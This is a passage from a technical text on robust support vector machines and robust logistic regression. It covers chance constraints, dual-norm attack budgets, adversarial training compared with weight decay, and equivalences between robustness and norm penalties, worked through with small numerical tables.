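| Breast cancer | 84.4% | 97.2% | 92.6% |
| Ionosphere | 63.3% | 85.4% | 87.8% |
| Sonar | 62.4% | 75.1% | 75.9% |
| Pima diabetes | 31.2% | 73.8% | 70.1% |

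The guarantee understates the accuracy by 13 to 43 percentage points, and for the diabetes data it is below 50%. The classifiers do about as well as the ordinary SVM, so a very pessimistic guarantee doesn't imply a poor classifier.

The guarantee also assumes that the estimated means and covariances are exact. El Ghaoui shows that errors in the covariances have the same effect as adding a regularisation term. Errors in the means do not change the hyperplane, but they weaken the guarantee. In his example, they reduce the effective κ from 2.87 to 1, which raises the bound on the classification error from 11% to 50%.

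### From a chance constraint to a cone

A chance constraint requires an inequality to hold with at least a stated probability. Bhattacharyya, Pannagadatta and Smola, in *A Second order Cone Programming Formulation for Classifying Missing Data*, treat an uncertain input x as Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. They require its margin to be at least 1 - ξ with probability at least κ. Three steps turn this requirement into a cone constraint.

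1. The margin y(w·x + b) is a linear function of x, so it is Gaussian too. Its mean is y(w·μ + b) and its standard deviation is √(wᵀΣw), which equals ||Σ^(1/2)w||_2.
2. The probability that the margin is at least 1 - ξ is therefore Φ((y(w·μ + b) - 1 + ξ) / ||Σ^(1/2)w||_2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.
3. Because Φ is increasing, this probability is at least κ exactly when y(w·μ + b) ≥ 1 - ξ + γ||Σ^(1/2)w||_2, with γ = Φ⁻¹(κ).

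The last inequality is the robust SVM constraint for an ellipsoid with shape Σ and radius γ. At κ = 0.5 the radius is zero, and the method reduces to an ordinary SVM trained on the means. Below 0.5 the radius is negative and the problem is no longer convex.

Shivaswamy and colleagues drop the Gaussian assumption and require the constraint to hold for every distribution with the given mean and covariance. A multivariate Chebyshev inequality gives the same cone constraint with a larger radius, γ = √(κ/(1 - κ)).

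| Required probability κ | Gaussian radius | Chebyshev radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 1.64 | 4.36 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 9.95 |

At 99%, not knowing the shape of the distribution makes the ellipsoid more than four times as wide. *A Survey of Support Vector Machines with Uncertainties* (2014) mentions an intermediate option, Bernstein bounds, which also use the range of the noise. They can be less conservative than Chebyshev bounds, but they require the elements of the data to be independent.

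Either radius can be much smaller than the one needed to enclose most of the noise. In 100 dimensions, an ellipsoid that contains 95% of a Gaussian distribution has a radius of about 11.2, whereas the chance constraint requires only 1.64. The constraint concerns movement in a single direction, towards the boundary, and most of the noise is in other directions. Setting ε based on the typical distance between a noisy input and its recorded position therefore makes the ball far too large.

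Both papers apply the method to missing values. They estimate the distribution of the missing features from the observed ones, fill the gaps with the conditional means, and use the conditional covariance as Σ. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested this on three medical and radar data sets with 8 to 34 features. They deleted half the features from either 50% or 90% of the examples and averaged the results over ten random versions of each data set. They measured error using the worst-case prediction over each test example's ellipsoid. By that measure, the robust classifier was slightly better than the ordinary one when 50% of the examples had gaps, and clearly better at 90%. This advantage is unsurprising because the method is designed to reduce that error. The ordinary error did not rise as κ increased, which is more informative.

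### Which weights resist sparse and dense attacks

The best weights depend on the attack because the robust hinge loss contains a dual norm. The effect of an l1 attack depends only on the largest absolute weight, so weights of similar size resist it best. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, examined how much this matters in practice. They call l1 attacks sparse, because the attacker changes few features, and l2 attacks dense.

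They compared ordinary SVMs, trained without the robust hinge loss, under five penalties: l2, l-infinity, l1, the elastic net (a mixture of l1 and squared l2) and a new "octagonal" mixture of l1 and l-infinity. They rely on Xu and colleagues' equivalence for a shared budget, but in their experiments each malicious test example had its own budget. The attacker knew the classifier exactly and minimised each example's score within that budget.

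The main experiments used two security tasks:

- The spam filter had 200 yes-or-no features, each recording whether an email contained a certain word, and the attacker could add or remove words.
- The detector of malicious PDF files had 114 features that counted keywords. The attacker could only add keywords, since removing them might break the file.

For each data set, Demontis and colleagues drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious samples, used half for training and half for testing, and repeated this five times. They measured the area under the ROC curve (a summary of detection rates at different thresholds) up to a false positive rate of 10%, as the attacker changed more features.

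The l-infinity penalty was the most robust to these sparse attacks on both tasks. The octagonal penalty gave reasonable security with far more zero weights, which matters on small devices. On handwritten digits, a sparse attack with an l1 budget of 2,000 grey levels and a dense attack with an l2 budget of 250 each altered a 9 to resemble an 8 to the classifier. The l-infinity and octagonal penalties were again better against the sparse attack, while the l2 and elastic-net penalties were better against the dense one.

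These results agree with the dual-norm rule, but the evidence for dense attacks is weak because it comes from a digit image chosen as an illustration. The tuning procedure also directly favored even weights, along with accuracy and sparsity, so the weights did not depend only on the penalties.

The real attacks also differ from an l1 ball. A word is either present or absent, so an attacker who changes k words can lower the score by at most the sum of the k largest absolute weights. This equals k times the largest absolute weight only if those k weights are equal in size. In the PDF task, adding a keyword helps the attacker only if its weight is negative, so a penalty designed for that attack would limit only negative weights, whereas the l-infinity penalty also restricts large positive ones.

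### Whether independent worst cases are too pessimistic

Xu and colleagues object that a separate budget for each example is too conservative, and their objection is strongest for measurement noise. The worst perturbations shift all the positive examples in one direction and all the negative examples in the opposite direction, bringing the classes closer together. If measurement errors are independent and equally likely to raise or lower a margin, the chance that 100 errors all lower their margins is about 1 in 10³⁰. A badly calibrated sensor does not bring the classes together either, because it shifts both in the same direction, raising the margins of one class and lowering those of the other.

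Preparing for such a case can reduce accuracy. In the one-feature example, suppose that new measurements err by up to 1.1 in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. A threshold at zero would misclassify only 4.5% of the measurements. But with ε = 1.1, the robust SVM sets w to zero and can't tell the classes apart.

One remedy is to keep the individual budgets but choose a smaller radius, as the Gaussian chance constraint does. In *Gaussian Robust Classification*, Ginodi (2010) instead replaces each input with a Gaussian distribution and minimises the average hinge loss over it. The adversary chooses only the shape of the distribution, within a limit on its total variance. For an example with margin 1 and a standard deviation of σ in the worst direction, the average loss is about 0.4σ||w||_2, while the robust hinge loss with ε = σ is σ||w||_2. In Ginodi's experiments,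 the method performed as well as an ordinary SVM, and sometimes slightly better.

The objection is much weaker when the perturbations come from an attacker who can alter every input, such as a spam sender. Each new input then arrives in its worst form, so the average robust hinge loss over the training examples estimates the average loss the attacker will cause.

In spam filtering, giving every example the same budget is too pessimistic, because spammers disguise their messages but senders of legitimate mail have no wish to look like spammers. Each example i can instead have its own radius ε_i, with ε_i = 0 for legitimate messages. The training problem remains convex, and the classifier no longer loses accuracy by guarding against disguised legitimate mail.

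## Robust logistic regression and its term-by-term match with the robust support vector machine

Logistic regression becomes robust through the same substitution as the SVM. Under an individual budget of ε, an example with margin m has a worst-case logistic loss of

log(1 + exp(-m + ε||w||_*)).

This robust logistic loss is the ordinary logistic loss evaluated at the robust margin, m - ε||w||_*. Unlike the robust hinge loss, it stays above zero however large the margin is.

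The logistic loss is convex and never increases with the margin, so the worst-case loss is convex in w and b. Every local minimum of robust logistic regression is therefore a global minimum, whatever the attack norm.

As in the robust SVM, one extra variable t can take the place of the norm:

minimise Σ_i log(1 + exp(-m_i + εt)) subject to ||w||_* ≤ t.

The objective is then smooth, and the norm's corners appear only in the constraint. Because of the exponentials, this version cannot be written as a linear or second-order cone programme, so it needs a more general convex solver or a gradient method. Shen and colleagues use an extra variable and a convex constraint for both losses, which lets their algorithm compute exact gradients without solving the inner maximisation. The algorithm enforces the constraint with a closed-form projection.

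The table compares the two losses on three examples with margins 3, 1 and -0.5. Here ||w||_* = 1 and ε = 0.5, so the worst perturbation lowers each margin by 0.5.

| Margin | Robust margin | Hinge loss | Robust hinge loss | Logistic loss | Robust logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.313 | 0.474 |
| -0.5 | -1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.974 | 1.313 |
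| Total | | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.336 | 1.866 |

The attack adds 1 to the total hinge loss and 0.53 to the total logistic loss. A penalty of ε||w||_* per example would add 1.5 to either total.

The differences come from the steepness of each loss, meaning how fast it rises as the margin falls. The attack raises an example's loss by ε||w||_* times the average steepness between the example's margin and its robust margin. The hinge loss has steepness 1 below a margin of 1 and 0 above it. The logistic loss has steepness 1/(1 + exp(m)), which is the probability the model gives the wrong label. For the third example, the attack raises this probability from 0.62 to 0.73 and the loss by 0.34, or 68% of ε||w||_*. Since neither loss is steeper than 1, the penalised loss is always at least as large as the robust loss.

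### The comparison with weight decay

Goodfellow and colleagues brought the robust logistic loss into deep learning. They derived it for the l-infinity attack, so their formula contains the l1 norm of w. The norm term must raise the loss for both labels, but the printed formula multiplies the norm by the label, so the attack would lower the loss on negative examples.

The attack described earlier on their classifier of 3s and 7s caused a 99% error rate at ε = 0.25, so 99% of the test images were either already misclassified or within 0.25 of the boundary in the l-infinity norm. The perturbation is the sign pattern of the weights, and they remark that a person would not readily connect this pattern with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

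*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) attributes part of this strange appearance to the sign operation. A pixel with a weight near zero changes as much as a pixel with a large weight, which produces a noisy border a few pixels wide. Perturbing the image along the gradient itself, with a limit on the l2 norm, causes nearly the same error with less distortion. The dual norms explain the smaller distortion. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.25 gives a perturbation of l2 length 7. An l2 attack that lowers the margin by the same amount has length 0.25||w||_1/||w||_2, which is below 7 unless all the weights have the same magnitude.

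In deep learning, a norm penalty is usually called weight decay. Goodfellow and colleagues call robust logistic regression somewhat similar to l1 weight decay, but they stress that weight decay adds the norm to the training cost, whereas the robust loss subtracts it from the margin. If the model learns to make confident predictions, the logistic loss flattens and the norm term has less and less effect, while weight decay continues at full strength. They add that the norm term's effect may never fade. A model that underfits keeps many small or negative margins, and adversarial training then makes the underfitting worse.

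The attack can add at most 0.5 to the logistic loss. Among the three examples above, it adds only 0.03 at a margin of 3 but 0.34 at a margin of -0.5.

Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that l1 weight decay is more pessimistic than adversarial training, and for two classes this follows from the limit on steepness. They argue that weight decay becomes even more pessimistic with more classes, because it treats each class's output as though an attacker could perturb it separately. They therefore expect weight decay to need a coefficient smaller than ε.

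Their evidence comes from maxout networks, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. On MNIST, adversarial training with ε = 0.25 gave good results. An l1 penalty on the first layer left the training error above 5%, even with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller than ε. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but brought no benefit. The comparison is weak evidence about linear classifiers, because the penalty adds up the weights of every unit in the first layer, while a linear classifier has a single weight vector.

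Other kinds of weight decay can help a network. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) trained two copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, the first with weight decay of 0.0001 and the second with 0.1. Perturbations needed larger l2 norms to change the second network's predictions, and they looked more meaningful to people. But the paper says that high weight decay is clearly not a complete solution.

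Random noise is much weaker than the worst perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the robust loss is an upper bound on the average loss under random noise of the same maximum size. For the earlier classifier with 10,000 weights of 0.01 each and an example with margin 1, moving each feature up or down by 0.01 at random raises the expected logistic loss by about 0.00001, from 0.313. The worst perturbation of that size raises it to 0.693.

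Their control experiments with maxout networks agree. The table gives the error on images altered by the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25.

| Training | Error under attack |
|---|---|
| Standard | 89.4% |
| Random change of +ε or -ε to each pixel | 86.2% |
| Uniform random noise between -ε and +ε | 90.4% |
| Adversarial training | 17.9% |

### A shift in distance and a change of scale

*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* describes the two methods geometrically: adversarial training translates the data relative to the loss, while weight decay scales the loss. The formula for the robust margin makes this precise. If d = m/||w||_* is the geometric margin of an example, its worst-case loss is

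L(||w||_*(d - ε)).

The worst-case perturbation of radius ε reduces every example's signed distance to the boundary by ε. The norm ||w||_* determines how quickly the loss grows as an example approaches and crosses the boundary.

Suppose that ||w||_* = 10 and ε = 0.5, and that two correctly classified examples lie at distances 0.6 and 0.4 from the boundary. Only the second is close enough for an attacker to move it across. Their ordinary logistic losses are 0.002 and 0.018, so they have almost no effect on where standard training places the boundary. Their robust logistic losses are 0.31 and 1.31. Weight decay would lower ||w||_* and so raise both ordinary losses, but the loss would still begin to rise steeply at d = 0 rather than at d = ε.

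Working from this picture, the paper reports an accuracy 40 percentage points above an earlier baseline, at a cost of 2.4% on unmodified data.

### How each loss weights the examples

The gradients of the two robust losses have the same form. Let g be the perturbation of size 1 that raises the score most, so that w·g = ||w||_*. The worst perturbation of example i is then -y_iεg. Where w is not zero and g is unique, the gradient of the total loss with respect to w is

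Σ_i p_i(-y_i x_i + εg),

where p_i is the steepness of the loss at the robust margin r_i = m_i - ε||w||_*:

- For the robust hinge loss, p_i is 1 if r_i is below 1 and 0 if r_i is above 1. At the corner, r_i = 1, it can take any value from 0 to 1.
- For the robust logistic loss, p_i = 1/(1 + exp(r_i)), a sigmoid function that falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the robust margin grows.

A gradient step moves w opposite to the gradient. The y_i x_i term raises the example's margin, and the εg term shrinks the norm. Both terms are weighted by p_i, so an example stops shrinking the norm once it stops affecting the fit.

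For the three examples above, the hinge weights are 0, 1 and 1, and the logistic weights are 0.08, 0.38 and 0.73. The total pull on the norm is ε times the sum of the weights, which is 1 for the hinge loss and 0.59 for the logistic loss. A penalty of ε||w||_* per example would exert a constant pull of 1.5.

The gradient can also be written as a sum over perturbed inputs, because -y_i x_i + εg equals -y_i(x_i - y_iεg). Each example therefore contributes its ordinary gradient, computed at its worst-case input. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of the notes for Mądry and Kolter's tutorial, derives this rule from Danskin's theorem. By that theorem, the gradient of a maximum is the ordinary gradient taken at the input that attains the maximum.

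The theorem requires the exact maximum, which can be computed for a linear classifier but generally not for a neural network. The chapter reports that, for networks, training works better the closer the attack comes to the maximum. It tests adversarial training on a convolutional network that recognises all ten MNIST digits, with an l-infinity radius of 0.1 and an attack of 20 gradient steps. After standard training, the network misclassified 1.1% of unmodified test images and 71% of attacked ones. Adversarial training reduced these errors to 0.9% and 2.8%. The chapter warns that the improvement on unmodified images is peculiar to MNIST. A stronger attack could raise the error on attacked images above 2.8%.

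Setting the gradient to zero gives a condition that both methods share. Suppose that there is no other penalty, that the best w is not zero and that at least one weight p_i is positive. Then

Σ_i p_i y_i x_i = εg Σ_i p_i.

The matching condition for the intercept is Σ_i p_i y_i = 0, so the positive examples have the same total weight as the negative ones. Together, the two conditions imply that the weighted class means differ by 2εg. The attack moves every positive example by -εg and every negative one by +εg, which makes the two weighted means equal. The robust SVM and robust logistic regression differ only in the weights they use to compute these means.

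Under an l-infinity attack, the condition also determines which features the classifier drops. Feature j can keep a weight of zero if

|Σ_i p_i y_i x_ij| ≤ ε Σ_i p_i.

In words, its weighted average signal must be at most ε. With an l1 penalty of λ||w||_1, the right-hand side would be the constant λ, but in the robust methods it shrinks as the fit improves because the weights p_i fall.

### The hinge loss as a limit

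A single family of losses connects the two methods. For any β above zero, define the scaled robust loss as

(1/β) log(1 + exp(β(1 - m + ε||w||_*))).

Let z = 1 - m + ε||w||_*, so that the robust hinge loss is max(0, z). Taking out the larger of the two terms inside the logarithm gives

(1/β) log(1 + exp(βz)) = max(0, z) + (1/β) log(1 + exp(-β|z|)).

The last term is the amount by which the scaled loss exceeds the robust hinge loss. It is always positive, and its maximum, at z = 0, is (log 2)/β. This maximum does not depend on ε or the attack norm, and it goes to zero as β grows.

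The next table applies the scaled loss to the same three examples, whose total robust hinge loss is 2.5.

| β | Weights p_i at margins 3, 1 and -0.5 | Total scaled loss | Largest possible total excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18, 0.62, 0.88 | 3.30 | 2.08 |
| 2 | 0.05, 0.73, 0.98 | 2.69 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 0.00, 0.92, 1.00 | 2.52 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.00, 0.99, 1.00 | 2.50 | 0.21 |

The weights approach the hinge loss weights of 0, 1 and 1. The actual excess is far below the bound because the bound is tight only when an example's robust margin is exactly 1.

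If a classifier minimises the average scaled loss, the same bound applies to its average robust hinge loss, which is at most (log 2)/β above the lowest possible value, or 0.007 when β = 100. A larger β also makes the loss bend more sharply near z = 0, where its second derivative in z is β/4, so gradient descent generally needs shorter steps.

The member of this family with β = 1 is log(1 + exp(1 - m + ε||w||_*)), which is the robust logistic regression loss with an extra 1 in the exponent. An example therefore needs a margin larger by 1 to reach the same loss as in robust logistic regression.

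### When the best classifier ignores its input

When ε is large enough, setting w to zero minimizes the worst-case loss. If there are equally many positive and negative examples, this starts at the same ε for the hinge and logistic losses.

Let μ be the average of y_i x_i over the training examples. With balanced classes, μ is half the difference between the class means. Suppose also that the training problem has no other penalty.

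1. At w = 0 and b = 0, every robust margin is zero. While w stays at zero, no other intercept gives a lower total loss.
2. A small step to w = v changes the average robust margin by v·μ - ε||v||_*. Changing the intercept has no first-order effect on the average loss, because it helps one class as much as it harms the other.
3. To first order, the average loss therefore changes by k(ε||v||_* - v·μ), where k is the steepness of the loss at a margin of zero. It is 1 for the hinge loss and 1/2 for the logistic loss.
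4. Because both problems are convex, w = 0 is optimal exactly when no step lowers the loss to first order, which means that v·μ ≤ ε||v||_* for every v.
5. The largest value of v·μ over all v with ||v||_* at most 1 is ||μ||, since the dual of a dual norm is the original norm. The condition is therefore ||μ|| ≤ ε.

Both robust methods thus set w to zero once ε reaches half the distance between the class means, measured in the attack norm. The constant k differs between them, but it only affects how fast the loss changes, not whether it rises or falls. The spread of each class around its mean does not affect the threshold.

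The threshold can be low even when ordinary accuracy is high. In the earlier example with 10,000 features, each feature had an average signal of 0.005, and the classifier made fewer than one error in a million. The l-infinity norm of μ is 0.005, so with enough training data, robust training at ε = 0.01 gives every feature a weight of zero. Under an l2 attack, the threshold for the same data is 0.005 × 100 = 0.5.

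Both methods can also set w to zero when a nonzero w would still classify most examples correctly. Suppose that a single feature takes the value 1 for ten examples, nine of them positive, and the value -1 for ten others, nine of them negative. The average of y_i x_i is 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8, so both methods set w to zero once ε reaches 0.8. But the intervals around 1 and -1 do not meet until ε = 1, so at ε = 0.9 a boundary at zero would still classify 90% of the examples correctly under every allowed perturbation. The two misclassified examples, one at each value, have negative robust margins for any positive w, and the average loss increases as those margins become more negative.

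With unbalanced classes, the two thresholds can differ. At w = 0, the best intercept for the logistic loss is the logarithm of the ratio of positive to negative examples. This intercept gives both classes the same total weight, so the same calculation applies and the logistic threshold is still half the distance between the class means.

For the hinge loss, the best intercept at w = 0 puts every example of the larger class at the corner of the loss, where the weights p_i can take any value from 0 to 1. The larger class's weight can then all go to its examples nearest the smaller class, which lowers the ε at which w becomes zero. For example, with positive examples at 1 and 5 and a negative example at -1, the class means are 3 and -1, so robust logistic regression sets w to zero when ε is at least 2, half the distance between the means. The robust SVM does so when ε is at least 1, half the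 distance between -1 and the nearer positive example.

### Support vectors, smoothness and probabilities

The next table sets out the main similarities and differences when both methods use the same attack norm and radius.

| | Robust SVM | Robust logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perturbation for a given w | -y_iεg | -y_iεg |
| Weight of an example | 0 or 1, except at the corner | Between 0 and 1 |
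| Examples that affect the solution | Those with a robust margin of at most 1 | All of them |
| Corners in the loss | At a robust margin of 1, and where the norm has corners | Only where the norm has corners |
| Threshold for w = 0, balanced classes | Half the distance between class means | Half the distance between class means |
| Threshold for w = 0, unbalanced classes | At most half that distance | Half that distance |
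| Robustly separable data, no penalty | Reaches zero loss at a finite w | Has no finite solution |
| Output | A score | A score and a probability |

With a squared l2 penalty, deleting an example whose robust margin exceeds 1 leaves the robust SVM unchanged. In robust logistic regression, deleting any example can change the solution, though examples with large robust margins have very little effect. An example's weight is 0.076 at a robust margin of 2.5 and 0.00005 at 10.

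Making logistic regression robust adds corners to its otherwise smooth loss. For one positive example at x = 1, with b = 0 and ε = 0.5, the robust logistic loss is log(1 + exp(-w + 0.5|w|)), whose slope jumps from -0.75 to -0.25 as w passes zero. Under an l-infinity attack, the same kind of corner appears wherever any single weight is zero. These corners allow the solution to contain exact zeros, but a gradient method needs a rule for handling them. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* provides one in its convention for coordinates with zero weight, described earlier. PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, follows the same convention.

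Robust optimisation can also protect both methods against instability, where small changes to the training data produce a very different classifier. In *Stable Classification*, Bertsimas, Dunn and Paskov (2022) applied it to SVMs, logistic regression and two methods based on decision trees. They report improvements on 30 data sets, with between 100 and 10,000 observations and features. They aimed to make training stable, so their results do not measure how well either classifier withstands an attack on new inputs.

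Unlike the support vector machine, logistic regression gives probabilities, and robust training changes their meaning. In the data set of twenty examples above, 90% of the examples at x = 1 are positive, and ordinary logistic regression predicts exactly 90% there. With ε = 0.5, the robust weight falls from 2.20 to about 1.63, and the predicted probability falls to 84%. The robust model's probabilities are too close to 50% for unperturbed inputs because they were fitted to perturbed ones. Getting accurate probabilities for unperturbed inputs would require recalibrating the scores after training.

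## When robustness equals an ordinary norm penalty

With individual budgets, both robust methods keep the norm of the weights inside the loss, so its effect on an example depends on that example's margin. A shared budget can bring the norm outside. The perturbations δ_1, ..., δ_N may then have any sizes that add up to at most c. Xu and colleagues proved that, if no linear classifier separates the two classes, then for every w and b

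max over Σ_i ||δ_i|| ≤ c of Σ_i max(0, 1 - y_i(w·(x_i + δ_i) + b)) = Σ_i max(0, 1 - m_i) + c||w||_*.

The right-hand side is the training objective of an SVM with a norm penalty. Since the two sides are equal for every classifier, minimising either gives the same result. Adding the same function of w and b to both sides, whatever its form, does not change this. Bertsimas and Fertis found the linear case independently in 2008.

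Xu and colleagues swap the norms in their statement of the theorem, measuring perturbations in the dual norm and penalising c||w||. The result is the same because the dual of a dual norm is the original norm.

The proof fixes a classifier and lets the attacker perturb each example i by a vector of norm at most a_i, where the a_i add up to at most c. The robust margin formula then gives a worst-case loss of max(0, 1 - m_i + a_i||w||_*) on that example.

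1. No attack adds more than c||w||_* to the total. The hinge loss never rises by more than the margin falls, so example i adds at most a_i||w||_*, and these amounts sum to at most c||w||_*. This half of the proof holds for any data.
2. Some attack adds exactly c||w||_*. Because the data are not separable, at least one example has a margin of zero or less. Its hinge loss is already positive, so if the attacker spends the whole budget there, the loss rises by the full c||w||_*.

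The table returns to the three examples with margins 3, 1 and -0.5 and ||w||_* = 1.

| Budget | Margins after a worst attack | Hinge losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1, -0.5 | 0, 0, 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Shared, c = 0.5 | 3, 1, -1 | 0, 0, 2 | 2.0 |
| Individual, ε = 0.5 | 2.5, 0.5, -1 | 0, 0.5, 2 | 2.5 |
| Shared, c = 1.5 | 3, 1, -2 | 0, 0, 3 | 3.0 |

The last two budgets allow the same total movement. Under individual budgets, the 0.5 allotted to the first example has no effect because that example's hinge loss stays at zero, whereas a shared budget lets the attacker use that 0.5 on the third example.

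Either kind of budget can be the more pessimistic choice, depending on how the errors are distributed. A box that contains every attack under a shared budget is far too large. But a shared budget that covers every attack under individual budgets of ε must be Nε, and it then gives the higher worst-case loss. If one measurement in 1,000 is off by 10 and the rest are exact, a shared budget of 10 covers the error, while equal individual budgets of 10 allow a total movement of 10,000. If all 1,000 measurements are off by about 0.1, the shared budget has to be about 100, and individual budgets of 0.1 are less pessimistic.

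### What the proof requires

The second step uses non-separability only to find one example with a margin of at most 1, on which the attacker can use the whole budget. The exact shape of the budget matters much less. Xu and colleagues obtain the same penalty when the attacker may alter only one example, by up to c, and when the limit is Σ_i √(c||δ_i||) ≤ c, under which an attacker who moves two examples equally can move each by only c/4. In all these cases the attacker can move a single example by c and can never move the examples by more than c in total.

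The set of perturbations can also have a shape other than a norm ball. For an ellipsoid, the penalty becomes c√(wᵀSw). Xu and colleagues conclude that using the usual l2 penalty means implicitly assuming noise of equal size in every direction, and that a penalty fitted to the actual noise may work better.

A cap on how far each example can move can break the equality. Suppose the three examples share a budget c, but none may move by more than 0.5. With c = 1, the second and third examples move by 0.5 each, and the total hinge loss is 2.5, equal to the penalised loss. With c = 1.5, the remaining 0.5 can only go to the first example, where it doesn't increase the hinge loss, so the total stays at 2.5 while the penalised loss rises to 3.0.

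Without a cap, the worst case has a simple formula even when every margin exceeds 1. The total loss is convex in the perturbations, so some worst attack spends everything on one example, and the best choice is the one with the smallest margin, m_min. The total hinge loss then rises by

max(0, c||w||_* - max(0, m_min - 1)).

If m_min is at most 1, this is the full penalty. Otherwise the loss rises only after the attacker has removed the excess m_min - 1.

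### Separable data

Suppose that the data are separable, and let D be the largest geometric margin that any linear classifier achieves on its nearest training example. If D exceeds c, the robust problem reaches zero loss. The attacker could use the whole budget c on any one example, so zero loss requires every functional margin to be at least 1 + c||w||_*. The classifier with geometric margin D meets this condition when w is scaled so that ||w||_* is at least 1/(D - c). The penalised loss, however, never reaches zero, because w = 0 leaves a positive hinge loss and any other w has a positive norm.

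The earlier data set with a single feature, a positive example at 1 and a negative one at -1 has D = 1. With c = 0.5 and b = 0, the losses are:

| w | Hinge loss | Worst case, shared budget | Hinge loss plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two objectives agree until both margins reach 1. After that, the worst-case loss keeps falling while the penalised loss rises, so any w of at least 2 minimises the robust objective, while w = 1 minimises the penalised one.

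If D is smaller than c, the two problems have the same solutions even though the data are separable. When every margin exceeds 1, the worst-case loss is 1 + c||w||_* - m_min, where m_min is the smallest margin. Since m_min ≤ D||w||_* < c||w||_*, shrinking w and b by the same factor lowers this loss until the smallest margin reaches 1. The two objectives are equal whenever the smallest margin is at most 1.

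The penalised classifier remains robust when D exceeds c, even though the equality fails. Rescaling the classifier with geometric margin D so that its smallest margin is 1 gives it zero hinge loss and a norm of 1/D. The smallest penalised loss is therefore at most c/D, which is less than 1. By the first half of the proof, no attack within the budget can raise the penalised SVM's total hinge loss above this minimum. An example on or beyond the boundary has a hinge loss of at least 1, so no perturbation of size c can push any training example to the boundary.

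### The budget behind a squared norm

The soft-margin SVM penalises ½||w||_2² and multiplies the hinge losses by C. The trained classifier determines the constant c in the equivalent norm penalty.

Let ŵ be the solution of the soft-margin problem. After division by C, the gradient of the squared penalty at ŵ is ŵ/C. The gradient of the norm penalty c||w||_2 at the same point is cŵ/||ŵ||_2. The two are equal when

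c = ||ŵ||_2 / C.

With this c, ŵ also minimises the hinge loss plus the norm penalty. On non-separable data, an SVM trained with C = 10 that ends with ||ŵ||_2 = 2 is therefore the best classifier against perturbations that share an l2 budget of 0.2. The budget depends on ŵ, so it is unknown until training ends. The match fails when the norm penalty is strong enough to set w to zero, because a squared penalty generally does not do this for any finite constant.

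Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, add that the squared penalty is not the worst case over a Wasserstein ball. Only the unsquared norm's constant equals the size of a perturbation budget.

### Protection when an attacker alters every input

The equivalence gives a regularised SVM a guarantee on its training data. If the perturbations total at most c in size, the total hinge loss is at most the value of the penalised objective. Each misclassified example adds at least 1 to the hinge loss, so this value also limits the number of training errors the attacker can cause.

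The guarantee covers an attacker who moves each of N inputs by ε only if c is at least the total perturbation, Nε. Typically, c is much smaller. With 1,000 examples, C = 1 and ||ŵ||_2 = 2, the shared budget c is 2, or 0.002 per example. Changing every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.1 is an l2 perturbation of length 2.8, so covering this attack on 1,000 images would require c = 2,800.

Raising c to Nε makes the penalised loss an upper bound on the individual-budget loss, but it does not make the SVM equivalent to the robust SVM. In the three-example table, the bound is 3.0 and the worst-case loss is 2.5. The two objectives are equal only for classifiers that give every example a margin of at most 1.

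For random noise, Xu and colleagues suggest choosing c from the distribution of the total disturbance. If the total stays below c with probability 95%, the hinge loss on the noisy data is no higher than the penalised objective with probability at least 95%. If c is uncertain and one minimises the worst-case loss averaged over it, the penalty constant is the mean of c, because the penalty is proportional to c. For example, if c is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the constant is 2. They also propose estimating the size and direction of the noise by splitting the training set in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other.

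The equivalence has been used to explain Trafalis and Gilbert's observation that a norm-regularised classifier often outperforms one trained with individual budgets when noise is neutral rather than adversarial. This explanation is plausible for small c, but at c = Nε the regularised classifier protects against perturbations beyond those the individual budgets allow.

### The logistic loss under a shared budget

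The logistic loss is also convex, so a worst attack under a shared budget again spends everything on the example with the smallest margin, where the loss is steepest. In the three-example case with c = 0.5, the choices are:

| Example attacked | Margin before and after | Rise in logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 to 2.5 | 0.030 |
| Second | 1 to 0.5 | 0.161 |
| Third | -0.5 to -1 | 0.339 |

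The worst case adds 0.339 to the total, less than the penalty of 0.5. The hinge attacker could choose either the second or the third example with the same result, but the logistic attacker has only one best target.

The rise is always below the penalty because the steepness of the logistic loss is below 1 at every finite margin. The size of the gap has an exact formula. Let a = c||w||_*. Since log(1 + exp(-m)) equals log(1 + exp(m)) - m, the penalty exceeds the rise by

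log(1 + exp(m_min)) - log(1 + exp(m_min - a)).

On non-separable data, m_min is at most zero, so the gap is less than log 2, or about 0.69. This bounds the total over all examples, regardless of their number or the size of c. With 1,000 examples, the penalty overstates the average worst-case loss by less than 0.0007. Logistic regression with an l1 or l2 penalty on non-separable data is therefore almost, but not exactly, a robust classifier for a shared budget. On separable data the gap can be much larger, since log(1 + exp(m_min)) is close to m_min when m_min is large.

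### Average budgets

The penalty is also exact for the logistic loss under an average budget. This budget lets the attacker split each training example's probability mass of 1/N and move the parts separately, as long as the average distance moved is at most ρ. A shared budget of c = Nρ is the special case in which the attacker doesn't split any example's mass.

The table uses the three-example case with ρ = 0.5/3, which corresponds to c = 0.5. It shows what happens when the attacker moves only part of the third example's mass, and moves it further. The last column multiplies the rise in average loss by 3 so that it can be compared with the earlier totals.

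| Share of the third example moved | Distance | Rise in total logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.339 |
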